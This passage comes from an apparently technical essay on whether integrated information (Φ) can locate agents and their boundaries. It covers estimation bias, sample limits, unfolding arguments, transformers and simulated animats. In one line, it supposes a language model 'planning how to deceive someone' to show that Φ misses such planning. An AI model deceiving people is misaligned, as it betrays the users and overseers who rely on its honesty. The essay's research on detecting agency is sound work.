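The same thing can happen over time. Suppose units 1 and 2 receive new coin tosses at each step, while unit 3 becomes the exclusive-or of the previous values of all three. The whole system carries 1 bit from past to present, and whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit across every cut. But the corrected Φ of every pair is 0, because the previous values of any two units don't help predict unit 3 without the third. The method used on the neuronal cultures would therefore find no complex in this system.

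Riedl and Rosas acknowledge a similar limit for their pairwise test of emergence, and it also applies to measurements on pairs of attention heads in language models. It applies as well to the Gaussian calculations that make Queyranne's algorithm fast in practice. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means and the covariances between pairs. The three coin variables have zero pairwise covariance, so the Gaussian formula gives 0 information across every cut. The algorithm is exact for the function it is given, but here that function does not reflect the structure of the variables.

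It is unclear how common pure parity is in trained networks. Most real dependence is probably at least partly detectable in pairs of variables, and in those cases a pairwise graph is a reasonable first step. But an empty pairwise graph is not evidence that no integrated subsystem exists.

### Bias from limited data

Estimating information from the joint distribution of many variables would avoid this problem, but it takes far more data. The usual approach is to divide each variable's range into bins, count how often each combination of bins occurs, and use the observed frequencies as probabilities. The resulting estimate of mutual information is biased upwards.

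Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent, with $K$ occupied bins each, and there are $N$ samples. The true mutual information is 0. The estimate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed joint frequencies and the product of the observed marginals. Chance makes these differ slightly in each cell of the table:

$$\hat p(x,y)=\hat p(x)\,\hat p(y)\,(1+\epsilon_{xy})$$

Using $(1+\epsilon)\ln(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon+\epsilon^2/2$, the divergence is

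$$\hat I\approx\sum_{x,y}\hat p(x)\,\hat p(y)\Big(\epsilon_{xy}+\tfrac12\epsilon_{xy}^2\Big)$$

The first term sums to zero because both distributions sum to 1. The second term is always positive and equals $\chi^2/(2N)$, where $\chi^2$ is the statistic in the standard test of independence. Its average is the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed, which is $(K-1)^2$. The average estimate for independent variables is therefore

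$$\hat I\approx\frac{(K-1)^2}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. With 8 bins and 150 samples, the bias is $49/300\approx0.16$ nats, or 0.24 bits. Two unrelated AI agents would appear to share that much information after 150 messages. The formula is only rough at this sample size, since the average cell contains about two samples. The errors also accumulate, because a cut that isolates one of 900 units crosses 899 links, each with its own bias.

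For two groups of variables with $K_A$ and $K_B$ joint states, the bias in the mutual information estimate is about $(K_A-1)(K_B-1)/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Ten binary units split into halves have 32 states on each side, so keeping the bias below 0.01 nats takes about 48,000 samples. Twenty units take about 52 million. Queyranne's algorithm avoids searching exponentially many cuts, but without an assumption such as a Gaussian distribution, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of units.

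The bias can also change which cut appears to lose the least information. Cutting a set of ten independent binary units loses no information, wherever the cut is made. But the bias is proportional to $31\times31=961$ for a cut into halves and to $1\times511=511$ for a cut that isolates one unit, so isolating one unit will usually appear to lose less.

A common remedy is to shuffle the samples of one variable, which removes any real dependence, and subtract the average estimate for the shuffled data from the original estimate. With time series, shuffling also removes each variable's memory of its own past, so two unrelated signals that both drift slowly can still seem to share information after the subtraction. Shifting one whole series in time relative to the other is safer because it leaves the drift intact. Toker and Sommer instead extrapolated their estimates to an infinite amount of data.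 Their severed networks should have had a Φ of zero, but the estimates were slightly positive even with 100,000 time points. Extrapolation brought them significantly closer to zero.

### Deterministic networks with continuous values

In many artificial networks, the mutual information between layers has no useful value until someone adds noise or bins the activations. Suppose a layer's activations $Y$ are a fixed function of the previous layer's activations $X$, and both vary continuously. Then $X$ determines $Y$ exactly, so $I(X;Y)$ is infinite.

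Binning makes the value finite but dependent on the bin width. When the bins are narrow, halving their width adds about 1 bit for every dimension along which $Y$ varies. With very narrow bins and a limited set of inputs, the estimate stops depending on the network. If 1,024 different prompts produce 1,024 different activation patterns, each in its own bin, the estimate is $\log_2 1024=10$ bits for every layer. Setting the bin width to the finite precision with which computers store activations would mostly measure the number format.

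Adding noise to the activations has a similar effect. If $Y$ is a Gaussian signal with standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mutual information between the signal and its noisy version is

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This is 3.3 bits when the signal is ten times as large as the noise, and 6.6 bits when it is a hundred times as large. Choosing the noise level means deciding how small a difference in activation counts. The choice can be sensible, for example if smaller differences have no effect on the output. But researchers need to make it before the search and report it with the result, since a different noise level may change which cut is weakest.

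### What samples can certify

David McAllester and Karl Stratos showed that a lower bound on mutual information that is reliable for every distribution cannot be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples. This limit applies even when the quantity is well defined and its estimator is unbiased.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. A variable shares all of its entropy with an exact copy of itself, so a method that certifies high mutual information could also certify high entropy. Suppose the variable is uniform over $M$ values. If $M$ is much larger than $N^2$, a sample of size $N$ will almost certainly contain no repeats, and it will look the same whether $M$ is $10N^2$ or vastly larger. No method can therefore safely certify much more than $2\log_2 N$ bits. A million samples can support a bound of around 40 bits, while a bound of 100 bits would take about $2^{50}$ samples,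 or roughly $10^{15}$.

Two groups of a thousand units could easily share more than 100 bits. Researchers can still report such a figure if they assume a particular kind of distribution, but the figure is only as reliable as the assumption. This limitation may not matter much for finding boundaries, because a search compares cuts and rarely requires proof that any of them destroys a very large amount of information.

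Intervention gets around some of these limits but has its own price. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask how many interventions it takes to certify a claim such as "Φ exceeds 0.5 bits" for networks of four or five binary units. Their answer depends on the network's transition probabilities. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial, under the best choice of interventions, that distinguishes the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If the error rate must not exceed $\alpha$, the average number of trials is at least

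$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. This can happen when just one unit goes unrecorded. In one four-unit network, recordings of the other three units were compatible with any Φ from 0 to 1.13 bits.

A claim can be true by a wide margin and still be very hard to certify, because a tiny change in the network can change which cut IIT 4.0 selects and make Φ jump. A study by He and colleagues found 849 such jumps around 400 random networks, and 99% of them changed Φ by between 25% and 100%. Barrett and Seth found the same instability in their observational measure.

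Near one jump in Φ, Φ exceeded 0.5 by about 0.39 bits, however close the network was to the jump. But $D^*$ was $0.594h^2$, where $h$ is the distance to the jump, so halving the distance quadruples the minimum number of interventions needed for certification. At a distance of 0.01 and an error rate of 5%, certification takes at least 50,000 interventions, and the practical method needed 8 to 14 times the minimum.

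The number of transitions needed also depends on how one tests the claim. For one network, a method that first estimated all the transition probabilities needed 7.5 million transitions to have a 95% chance of establishing that Φ exceeded 1.004 bits. Knowing the wiring in advance reduced this to 260,000, and testing the claim directly, with the same knowledge, reduced it to 53,000. All these figures are for networks that *PyPhi* could analyse exactly from a known transition table.

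## High scores without agency and zero scores with it

Even an exact value of Φ is a poor guide to agents, because systems without goals can score highly and systems with goals can score zero. Most of the counterexamples come from the debate over whether Φ measures consciousness, and some matter more, and others less, for finding agents.

### Codes that integrate everything

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system of $n$ elements in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. Each element holds a number from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a large prime. At each step the system treats its numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at $n$ points. For example, two elements that hold $a$ and $b$ change to $a+b$ and $a+2b$. Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors on CDs and DVDs, use the same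 operation.

Aaronson scores a cut into $A$ and $B$ roughly as the early versions of integrated information theory did. He randomises $A$ while holding $B$ fixed, measures the entropy this produces in $B$'s next state, and adds the result for the opposite direction. In the polynomial system each side always affects the other as much as its size allows, so every cut destroys

$$2\min(|A|,|B|)\log_2 p$$

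bits. After division by the size of the smaller part, all the cuts tie. The rule gives no way to choose among them, so Φ could be anything from $2\log_2 p$ to $n\log_2 p$.

To get a definite value for Φ, Aaronson made the system *less* integrated. He kept half of the outputs and duplicated each one, which weakens one particular cut into halves enough that this cut determines Φ. Φ is then $(n/2)\log_2 p$, or half the information the system can hold. With $10^{14}$ elements, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, although the system only evaluates polynomials.

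### Why a few wires per gate are enough

Each element here depends on all the others, while real logic gates have only a few connections. Aaronson argues that sparse wiring can have the same effect if it forms an *expander*. In an expander, separating any $k$ gates (up to half of the total) from the rest cuts at least $hk$ links, where $h$ is a constant that does not shrink as the network grows. The table compares an expander with $h=0.1$ to two other ways of wiring $n$ gates.

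| Wiring | Links cut to halve 100 gates | 10,000 gates | 1,000,000 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square grid, cut down the middle | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expander | at least 5 | at least 500 | at least 50,000 |

Cutting many links can destroy little information, since the links could all carry the same bit. But if the gates are exclusive-or gates with at most $d$ two-way links each, the loss is at least proportional to the number of links cut. Suppose a cut severs $m$ links. We choose one of them and discard every other severed link that touches a neighbour of either end. Each end has at most $d$ neighbours across the cut, and each neighbour has at most $d$ links, so each choice uses up at most $2d^2$ links. Repeating this gives at least $m/(2d^2)$ chosen links, no two of which share an end or are joined by another severed link. If the gates on one side take random values,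 each chosen link passes an independent random bit to its own gate on the other side. Halving an expander therefore destroys at least $hn/(4d^2)$ bits in each direction, a bound that grows in proportion to $n$.

This shows that every even cut has a large loss. Establishing a large Φ also requires showing that no uneven cut has a smaller normalised loss, which Aaronson asserts but does not prove for sparse codes. Without the normalisation, which corrects for uneven cuts, no network of binary gates could score above 2 bits, because isolating a single gate loses at most 2 bits.

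The basic problem remains in IIT 4.0, under which Mayeux's exclusive-or rings are complexes of unlimited size but have no evident purpose. Trained networks may raise a similar difficulty, because Aaronson notes that a random matrix usually mixes information as thoroughly as his polynomial one. A densely connected recurrent layer could therefore score highly before it has learned anything. Scoring an untrained copy of the network as well would be a sensible control.

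### Accepting the conscious grid

Tononi accepted the conclusion. In his reply, quoted at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he went further and said that even a plain square grid of exclusive-or gates is conscious. Aaronson puts the Φ of such a grid at about $\sqrt n$, and that of a line of gates at a small constant. Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts about the brain rather than intuition. For example, the cerebellum has over four times as many neurons as the cortex, but its modules have few links with one another, and removing it hardly affects consciousness. He added that seeing a blank wall is a richly structured experience, because the viewer is aware of countless locations and their relations, and that a grid has the causal structure to account for this experience.

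Aaronson answered that we have to test a definition of consciousness on clear cases and reject it if it fails them, just as we would reject a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He also found Tononi inconsistent for treating it as known that the cerebellum does not produce consciousness, but not that a grid doesn't.

*Integrated information theory* offers a milder defence. A grid whose gates are all off will stay off, so its experience would be an unchanging empty space. On this view, a high Φ need not mean a rich conscious life, and one should also consider how much the system's causal structure varies over time and how complex it is.

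A theory of consciousness can take Tononi's position because nobody can check independently whether a grid has experiences. But we can check for agency, under the working definition used here, by testing whether treating a system as goal-directed helps to predict what it does, and whether its policy changes when the mechanisms around it change. A fixed grid of exclusive-or gates fails the second test because each gate applies the same rule whatever surrounds it, so its high score is a false positive in a search for agents. A higher threshold would not help, because the purposeless systems can be made to score arbitrarily high.

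### Unrolling a network

Aaronson allows that a high Φ might still be *necessary* for consciousness. For agency, the reverse counterexample rules this out.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes how unrolling turns any recurrent network with a finite running time into a feedforward one that gives the same output for every input. To unroll a network of 100 units that runs for ten steps, we make ten copies of the units, one for each step, and connect each copy only to the next. The new network has 1,000 units, none of which can influence itself, even indirectly, so the network's Φ under IIT 4.0 is zero. Unrolling the Sokoban network for the length of a game would reduce the planner's causal Φ to zero without changing any of its moves.

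Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this equivalence against any theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
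3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
4. Internal measurements cannot serve as a prior indicator of consciousness, because the link between brain and consciousness is what the theory is supposed to explain.

They conclude that such a theory is false if it allows that the feedforward system may be conscious, and cannot be tested scientifically if it denies this.

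This dilemma does not arise in a search for agents. If agency depends on how well goals explain a system's actions, two systems that always act alike are either both agents or both not. An agent can then have zero Φ, and anyone who treats zero Φ as proof that a system is not an agent will miss some agents. For example, Doerig and colleagues mention that researchers have reached superhuman scores on Atari video games with both purely feedforward and recurrent networks.

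They also show how to raise a feedforward network's Φ without changing its behaviour, by inserting a module with a high Φ, such as Aaronson's polynomial system, followed by a feedforward part that reverses what the module did. The network's Φ is then that of the inserted module. A search for complexes would select the module, even though it contributes nothing to the task. An investigator could detect this by removing both the module and the reversing part and checking whether any action changes.

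An unrolled network is equivalent to a recurrent one only for a fixed number of steps, and it usually needs many more units. The recurrent network can continue indefinitely with the same units. Doerig and colleagues accept that a high Φ may therefore accompany efficient processing in brains, which have to fit inside a skull. Integration could similarly be useful evidence of agency in small systems that must act for a long time, even though agency doesn't require it.

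### Transformers and their hardware

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one forward pass. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Because nothing flows back within a pass, the activations in that pass have a Φ of zero under IIT 4.0, whether the model is completing a nursery rhyme or planning how to deceive someone.

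When the model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If we treat a given unit as the same variable in every pass, this creates a feedback loop, and a score of zero is no longer guaranteed. Models usually store intermediate results for earlier positions, but these feed only into the corresponding layers and those above them, so information can get from the top of the stack to the bottom only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits per step, even if the layers hold many thousands of activations. A measure that counts only the weaker direction across a cut between lower and upper layers could not exceed this figure.

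The loop can still be important, because the score for a single step captures little of how a model depends on its own text across steps. A 1,000-token plan can carry up to 16,600 bits from earlier passes to later ones, and a model that writes a plan and then follows it may depend on that text for almost everything it does across steps.

Proponents of IIT would not apply the theory to activations. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer, and argues for analysing the machine's physical components, such as its transistors. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, analyses a small model computer in this way. The computer has 117 binary units, including registers and a clock, and exactly simulates a four-unit system, using eight updates for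 each simulated step. The four-unit system is a single complex, while the computer as a whole scores zero and splits into 24 small complexes. Describing the computer in terms of larger components did not reproduce the four-unit system's structure either.

Marshall and colleagues then changed the program so that the computer simulated a different four-unit target. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the structures in the computer remained simple and much the same. This result matters more for a search for agents, because it shows that complexes in the hardware reflect the machine's design and reveal little about what it is running. If the same holds for the chips that run language models, a search at that level would find the same small circuits whether or not the model was planning. This is a conjecture, because those chips are far more parallel than the computer in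 the study. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to classical designs with central bottlenecks and leave open whether it applies to brain-inspired or quantum hardware.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) questions the starting point of such arguments, which first classify the candidate as a stored-program computer and then judge it by its hardware. It accepts that the relevant structure must be intrinsic to the system, but argues that a different physical medium is not decisive if it can play the relevant role. Someone looking for agents doesn't need to settle this. An engineer can set an activation and observe how the model's later actions change, which is enough to make activations suitable variables for the search. However, IIT's own results about computers no longer apply when the search uses activations as its variables.

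### The reply that structure is the target

Defenders of IIT respond to the unfolding argument by denying that behaviour should decide whether a system is conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is about "being" rather than "doing", so two systems with the same function can differ in consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example from the IIT 4.0 paper in which systems have the same function and overall dynamics but different values of Φ. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that this view separates consciousness from everything measurable, including the reports of experience on which the theory's axioms rest.

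Agency, as defined here, is largely about what a system does, so the defence does not make Φ a valid test for it. The point about structure is still useful in a weaker form, because two systems that have behaved alike on every test so far may rely on different mechanisms, and may behave differently once damaged, modified or run for longer.

He and colleagues show how easily internal measurements can distinguish such systems. They compare a recurrent network of four noisy parity units, with a Φ of 0.28 bits, to a feedforward chain with a Φ of zero. Both respond after two updates, and at that delay their outputs have the same probabilities for every input, so no number of behavioural trials at that delay could tell them apart. Recording one unit inside the network, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording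 all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same output probabilities, but testing at another delay or recording internally can distinguish the two.

### More than one value, or none

The ties in Aaronson's polynomial system are an early sign of a wider problem. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker argue that IIT 3.0, the 2014 version, often allows several equally valid values of Φ for one system, sometimes including both zero and a positive number. The calculation repeatedly selects a best candidate, but the definition does not determine which to use in a tie, and the choice can change Φ.

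*The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) identifies three further gaps in the same version. First, it compares probability distributions using a distance that depends on how far apart the system's states are. For binary units, that can be the number of units that differ, but units with more than two possible values have no single natural distance. *A Principled Infotheoretic ϕ-like Measure* (2014) also points out that this makes Φ depend on how the states are labelled, unlike ordinary information measures. Second, this version requires discrete states.

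Third, the system must have no memory beyond its present state. Suppose a light is on for two steps and then off for two. Someone who records only "on" or "off" cannot say how likely the light is to stay on, because that depends on how long it has been on already. IIT requires searching all possible descriptions of a system for the one with the highest Φ, so a single description with this kind of memory leaves Φ undefined. Adding history to the state does not always solve the problem. For a random walk recorded only as above or below some threshold, the required probability never settles on a value.

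IIT 4.0 fixes some of these problems. Albantakis and colleagues replaced the old distance with their own measure, the intrinsic difference, which they say is the only one consistent with the theory's postulates. Ties between cuts also no longer leave the value undetermined. If several cuts tie for the smallest normalised loss, the reference software uses the one with the largest total loss, according to He and colleagues.

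A tie rule makes the value of Φ unique but not stable. In one four-unit parity network, Φ is 1.13 bits at an exact four-way tie but falls to 0.33 bits after an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability. The two-stage rule again causes the jump, since a version that uses the same total loss for both selection and reporting does not jump at this point. The theory selects the same set of units before and after the drop, which matters more for finding boundaries because it shows that a jump in Φ need not mean a subsystem has appeared or dissolved.

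The other two gaps remain in IIT 4.0, according to *Integrated information theory*. They are more serious for a theory on which every physical system has one correct value than for an engineer who can fix the variables and time step in advance, though the engineer still has to choose the state carefully. A language model's activations from the latest pass are not enough to predict the next pass, which also uses the earlier text. The state therefore has to include that text or the stored results computed from it.

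### What carries over to the other measures

Observational and synergy measures also give these false positives. When a code or a grid of exclusive-or gates receives varied inputs, it produces dependence across every cut, which observational measures will detect. They detect nothing in an idle grid, because variables that never change carry no information, though causal Φ can still be high. Synergy measures are, if anything, more prone to false positives, because exclusive-or is the standard example of pure synergy. Pairwise methods may not flag such a grid, but only because they cannot detect parity, so they would also miss an agent that depends on parity.

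Feedforward systems can score above zero on these measures. A unit that copies its neighbour's coin tosses produces a positive score on all three observational formulas, and a one-way exclusive-or gate produces synergy. The exception is any method that scores a cut by its weaker direction, such as the one Taguchi and colleagues applied to brain networks. These measures can therefore detect dependence inside a single forward pass, but they will also give positive scores to ordinary pipelines in which each stage only passes data to the next.

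Barrett and Mediano note that the observational variants avoid the second and third gaps because they use the distribution of the recorded states. These variants can handle continuous variables, and systems with memory as long as the statistics stay constant. Their values are still not unique in a broader sense, because investigators have to choose among competing formulas, and a synergy measure also requires a redundancy function. Ties between cuts cause less trouble if the measure reports the minimum without normalisation, because all the tied cuts then give the same Φ. But the tied cuts can still divide the system in quite different places, so the boundary may remain uncertain.

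## Tests on small simulated agents and biological networks

Most counterexamples to Φ are systems designed to make it fail, so ordinary small systems are a fairer test. In systems of up to about ten binary units, researchers can calculate causal Φ for every subset and compare the subset with the highest Φ to a boundary they accept for other reasons.

### A sensor, a motor and an environment

*Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, 2018) describes a model with three units. An environment unit $E$ influences a sensor $S$, the sensor influences a motor $M$, and the motor influences the environment. A link from the motor to the sensor also lets the sensor and motor regulate their own input.

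Each unit has the value +1 or −1. At every step, unit $i$ adds up its weighted inputs to get $h_i$ and takes the value +1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2h_i}}$$

Each of the three links in the loop has a weight of 1, and each unit also influences itself with a weight of 0.25. Aguilera and colleagues varied the strength of the extra link from 0 to 3. Only the sensor-motor pair and the whole loop ever had a positive Φ, because the other two pairs are linked in only one direction.

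The table shows which set had the higher Φ. The last two columns are calculated from the formula and give the probability that the sensor's next value is +1 when the sensor and motor are both +1.

| Strength of the extra link | Most integrated set | Environment at +1 | Environment at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole loop | 92% | 18% |
| 1.1 | Changes with the system's state | 99% | 67% |
| 3 | Sensor and motor | 99.98% | 98.9% |

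With a strong extra link, the boundary found using Φ goes around the sensor and the motor, where most people would draw it. But at that strength the sensor hardly responds to the environment, and Aguilera and colleagues describe the pair as practically blind. This is a difficulty for using Φ to find agents, because the boundary is clearest when the pair is worst at sensing.

Aguilera and colleagues are more interested in the middle row. They suggest that an agent is a system whose causal boundary expands to take in part of the environment and contracts again, as it opens and closes loops with its surroundings. Let $\Delta$ be the Φ of the pair minus the Φ of the whole loop in the current state. Their tentative measure of agency is

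$$A = \langle|\Delta|\rangle - |\langle\Delta\rangle|$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over time. If one set always has the higher Φ, the two terms are equal and $A$ is 0. If the pair leads by 0.3 in 90% of the steps and the loop leads by 0.3 in the other 10%, the first term is 0.3, the second is 0.24, and $A$ is 0.06. In the three-unit model, $A$ was positive only in a narrow range around a link strength of 1.1.

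Calculating $A$ requires choosing the candidate agent in advance, and the larger set to compare it with. With three units there is only one sensible choice, but a large network could contain many nested pairs of sets in which the lead switches between the two sets over time, and $A$ would not show which pair is an agent with its environment. $A$ also leaves out goals. Aguilera and colleagues start from a definition in which an agent is distinct from its environment, is an active source of interaction with it, and regulates that interaction by its own goals or norms. $A$ addresses at most the first two conditions.

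They also tested $A$ on agents whose task was to stay in the light. The environment unit now represents which of two squares the agent occupies, and the sensor registers whether that square is lit. The light moves between the squares at random, on average every 32 steps. For each of 36 strengths of the coupling between agent and environment, a genetic algorithm adjusted the pair's six internal parameters over 5,000 generations to increase the time spent in the light.

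At most coupling strengths, more than half of the 20 best agents had an $A$ of zero, so agents can do well without a changing boundary. At a coupling of about 1, however, most had a positive $A$. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task is feasible there but hard enough that the agent has to filter a noisy input. The evidence for this is weak because they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the 20 agents may be close relatives from a single evolving population. The task was also difficult for such a small network. Even the best agents spent at most about two-thirds of their time in the light, compared with half for random movement.

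### The yeast cell cycle

*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applied causal Φ to an established model of how fission yeast divides. The model has nine binary units, which represent regulatory proteins that are present or absent. Each protein's next state depends on whether its activating or inhibiting inputs are stronger. From the normal starting point, the network passes through nine states that match the phases of cell division and stays in the last one. One unit, SK, sends signals but receives none, so only the other eight can belong to an integrated set.

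In the final state, only five subsets had a positive Φ. The eight units together scored highest, at 0.431. Two smaller sets were local maxima, a three-unit set with a Φ of 0.090 and a six-unit set with a Φ of 0.001.

The three-unit set agrees with a separate calculation. Of the network's 512 possible starting states, 378 lead to the normal final state. Holding one protein fixed at its final value increases that number only if the protein is Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1, the three members of the set. There are 56 ways to choose three units from eight, so the match is unlikely to be chance, although both calculations use the same wiring. Marshall and colleagues predict that disabling all three genes in real yeast would have a larger effect than disabling each one separately would suggest.

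However, the proteins that give an outsider the most control are a different set. Holding four particular proteins fixed sends every starting state to the normal final state, and no smaller set can do this. Only two of the four belong to the three-unit set, and the four together have an integrated information of zero as a mechanism. Finding which units to intervene on in an AI system may therefore require a different method from finding an integrated part.

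The boundary around the eight units was stable, as they formed a local maximum in all eight states of the cycle that could be analysed. A reduced network with only the links needed to reproduce the cycle had a Φ of zero, and its largest integrated part was a local maximum in three of the eight states. Marshall and colleagues conclude that function and integration are separate properties. This is true of the normal cycle, which both networks reproduce, but the additional links make the full network more likely to reach the normal final state from other starting points.

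Two things limit what the eight-unit result shows. First, the eight units are also the largest set in which every unit can reach every other by following the links, so a simple graph algorithm can find them without calculating Φ. Second, the Φ values are approximate, because Marshall and colleagues tried only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. For eight units, that is 16 of the 254 possible one-way cuts, so the true Φ could be lower.

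The model also has no cell membrane and almost no environment, so it could not test whether Φ separates a cell from its surroundings. Marshall and colleagues say a model with both would provide much stronger evidence.

### Animats in a maze

Animats are simulated creatures with small evolved brains. Each brain is a network of logic gates encoded by a genome. The animats that perform best at a task leave the most offspring, whose genomes mutate randomly. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, each animat had six sensors, four internal units and two motors, all binary. It had to cross a maze of parallel walls with one door in each. A signal in every doorway indicated whether the next door was to the right, but the signal disappeared once the animat moved on, so the animat needed memory to use it.

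The researchers evolved 64 separate populations for 50,000 generations. Across the runs, final fitness had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Φ of the main complex, but only 0.34 with the total information that the network carried from one step to the next. Looking for the weakest cut therefore added a great deal here, whereas it added nothing for some measures when Mediano and colleagues ranked six networks. Part of the 0.94 correlation comes from a gap between two groups of runs. Nearly all the runs that used the door signal passed 70% of the maximum fitness, while the rest stayed below about 60%. But a measure that only distinguished those two groups would on average have a rank correlation of at most 0.75.

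The boundary was less convincing than the score. The main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and only occasionally the memory unit. Yet memory was the hub of the network in the fittest animat, which reached 88% of the maximum. The mismatch probably arises because this version of Φ is a form of stochastic interaction, calculated from recorded behaviour. Several sensors facing the same wall can therefore make a set of sensors and motors appear integrated, even when that set excludes the unit that makes the animat competent.

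### Animats that catch blocks

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) used the 2014 version of causal Φ instead. The animats had two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. Each of the four tasks had 50 evolutionary runs of 60,000 generations. Fitness was the share of 128 blocks that the animat handled correctly.

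| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Highest fitness with Φ = 0 | Average correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 89.8% | 0.50 |

The correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.94 from the maze. The maze figure is a correlation across the final animats of different runs, while these are averages of the correlations between Φ and fitness over time within each line of descent.

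The tasks differ mainly in how much the animat has to remember. In Task 1, only the larger block can cover both sensors at once, so a single sensor reading can reveal the block's size. In Task 4, every block can cover both sensors, and the animat has to combine readings from at least three time steps. All eight runs that exceeded 90% fitness in Task 4 produced integrated networks. Disabling one sensor in Task 1 also led to higher Φ, because the animat then had to remember what it could otherwise have sensed at once.

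Still, good agents can have zero Φ. In Task 1, 13 runs ended with a perfect animat, and seven of those animats had zero Φ. In Task 2, six of the 22 perfect animats had zero Φ. One line of descent in Task 1 evolved an integrated set and later lost it, and its fitness jumped when the set disappeared. *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (2013) reports that maze animats needed a minimum complexity that rose with fitness, but the Task 1 results show that this doesn't hold for causal Φ in every task.

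Among all the perfect animats that appeared during evolution in Task 1, those with positive Φ had more varied solutions, showing 332 patterns of behaviour compared with 44 for those with zero Φ. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that such variety could help a population adapt when its environment changes. Φ would then be informative about how a population might evolve, even where it is a poor indicator of how well an individual performs now.

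Other agents can also make an environment more demanding. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) reports the highest Φ in animats that evolved in groups of medium or random size, and significantly lower Φ in those whose fitness did not depend on interacting with others. Φ was calculated for individual brains, so these results don't show that any group was integrated.

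### Comparing measures of autonomy

Equally successful agents can differ greatly in Φ, which raises the question of what Φ adds to a description of their behaviour. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares two equally fit animats, one feedforward and one integrated, and argues that only the integrated one is a causally autonomous entity. The argument applies the distinction between "being" and "doing" to goals instead of consciousness.

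*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) extended the comparison to 97 agents and many measures. The agents had at most four hidden units and evolved to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In the easiest of three conditions, each symbol always had the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings changed at random between trials, so the agent had to work them out and remember them or find another strategy. The comparison included only agents that completed every training path: all 50 from the easiest condition, and 31 of 50 and 16 of 50 from the other two.

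| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Information that the agent's own past adds about its next state, given its last four sensor readings | About 0 bits with fixed symbols and 1 bit with changing ones, with little variation within a condition |
| The same quantity when the investigator sets the states | Wide variation within each condition |
| Information flow from the environment into the agent, given the agent's state | Little difference between conditions, and no clear correlation with Φ |
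| Φ of the most integrated set of hidden units | Zero in every agent without feedback between units |
| Share of the hidden units in causing motor actions | Wide variation within each condition, and no correlation with the other autonomy measures |

The measure in the first row mostly reflects the task. Its 1 bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, and Albantakis notes that it might disappear if the measure included a longer history of sensor readings. Φ mostly reflects how the units are wired. Agents with and without feedback between units succeeded in all three conditions, and most of those in the easiest condition had no feedback and therefore zero Φ. A search that required a positive Φ would have rejected most of the agents that solved the easiest version perfectly.

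Krakauer and colleagues use the information flow in the third row to judge whether a boundary is in the right place. It has no clear correlation with Φ, which supports using the two as separate tests. The last row matters because an agent acts through its motors, and hidden units with a high Φ may have little connection to its actions.

### From a few binary units to larger systems

The animat studies searched for the most integrated set, called the complex, only among units already known to belong to the animat, so none of them looked for an agent in a world. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* observes that integrated information theory was designed for neural networks, the "inside" of agents, and not for detecting agents in a universe. In the block-catching animats, the sensors and motors had no feedback connections and so could not be part of the complex, which left 11 possible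 sets of two or more hidden units. Choosing a plausible set from 11 is much easier than finding one among the roughly $10^{30}$ subsets of a hundred units.

The link between Φ and task difficulty may also weaken as networks grow. An animat with four hidden units has to reuse them when a task requires more memory, and feedback is an efficient way to do so. A large neural network has far more units, so there is less reason to expect a hard task to produce integration.

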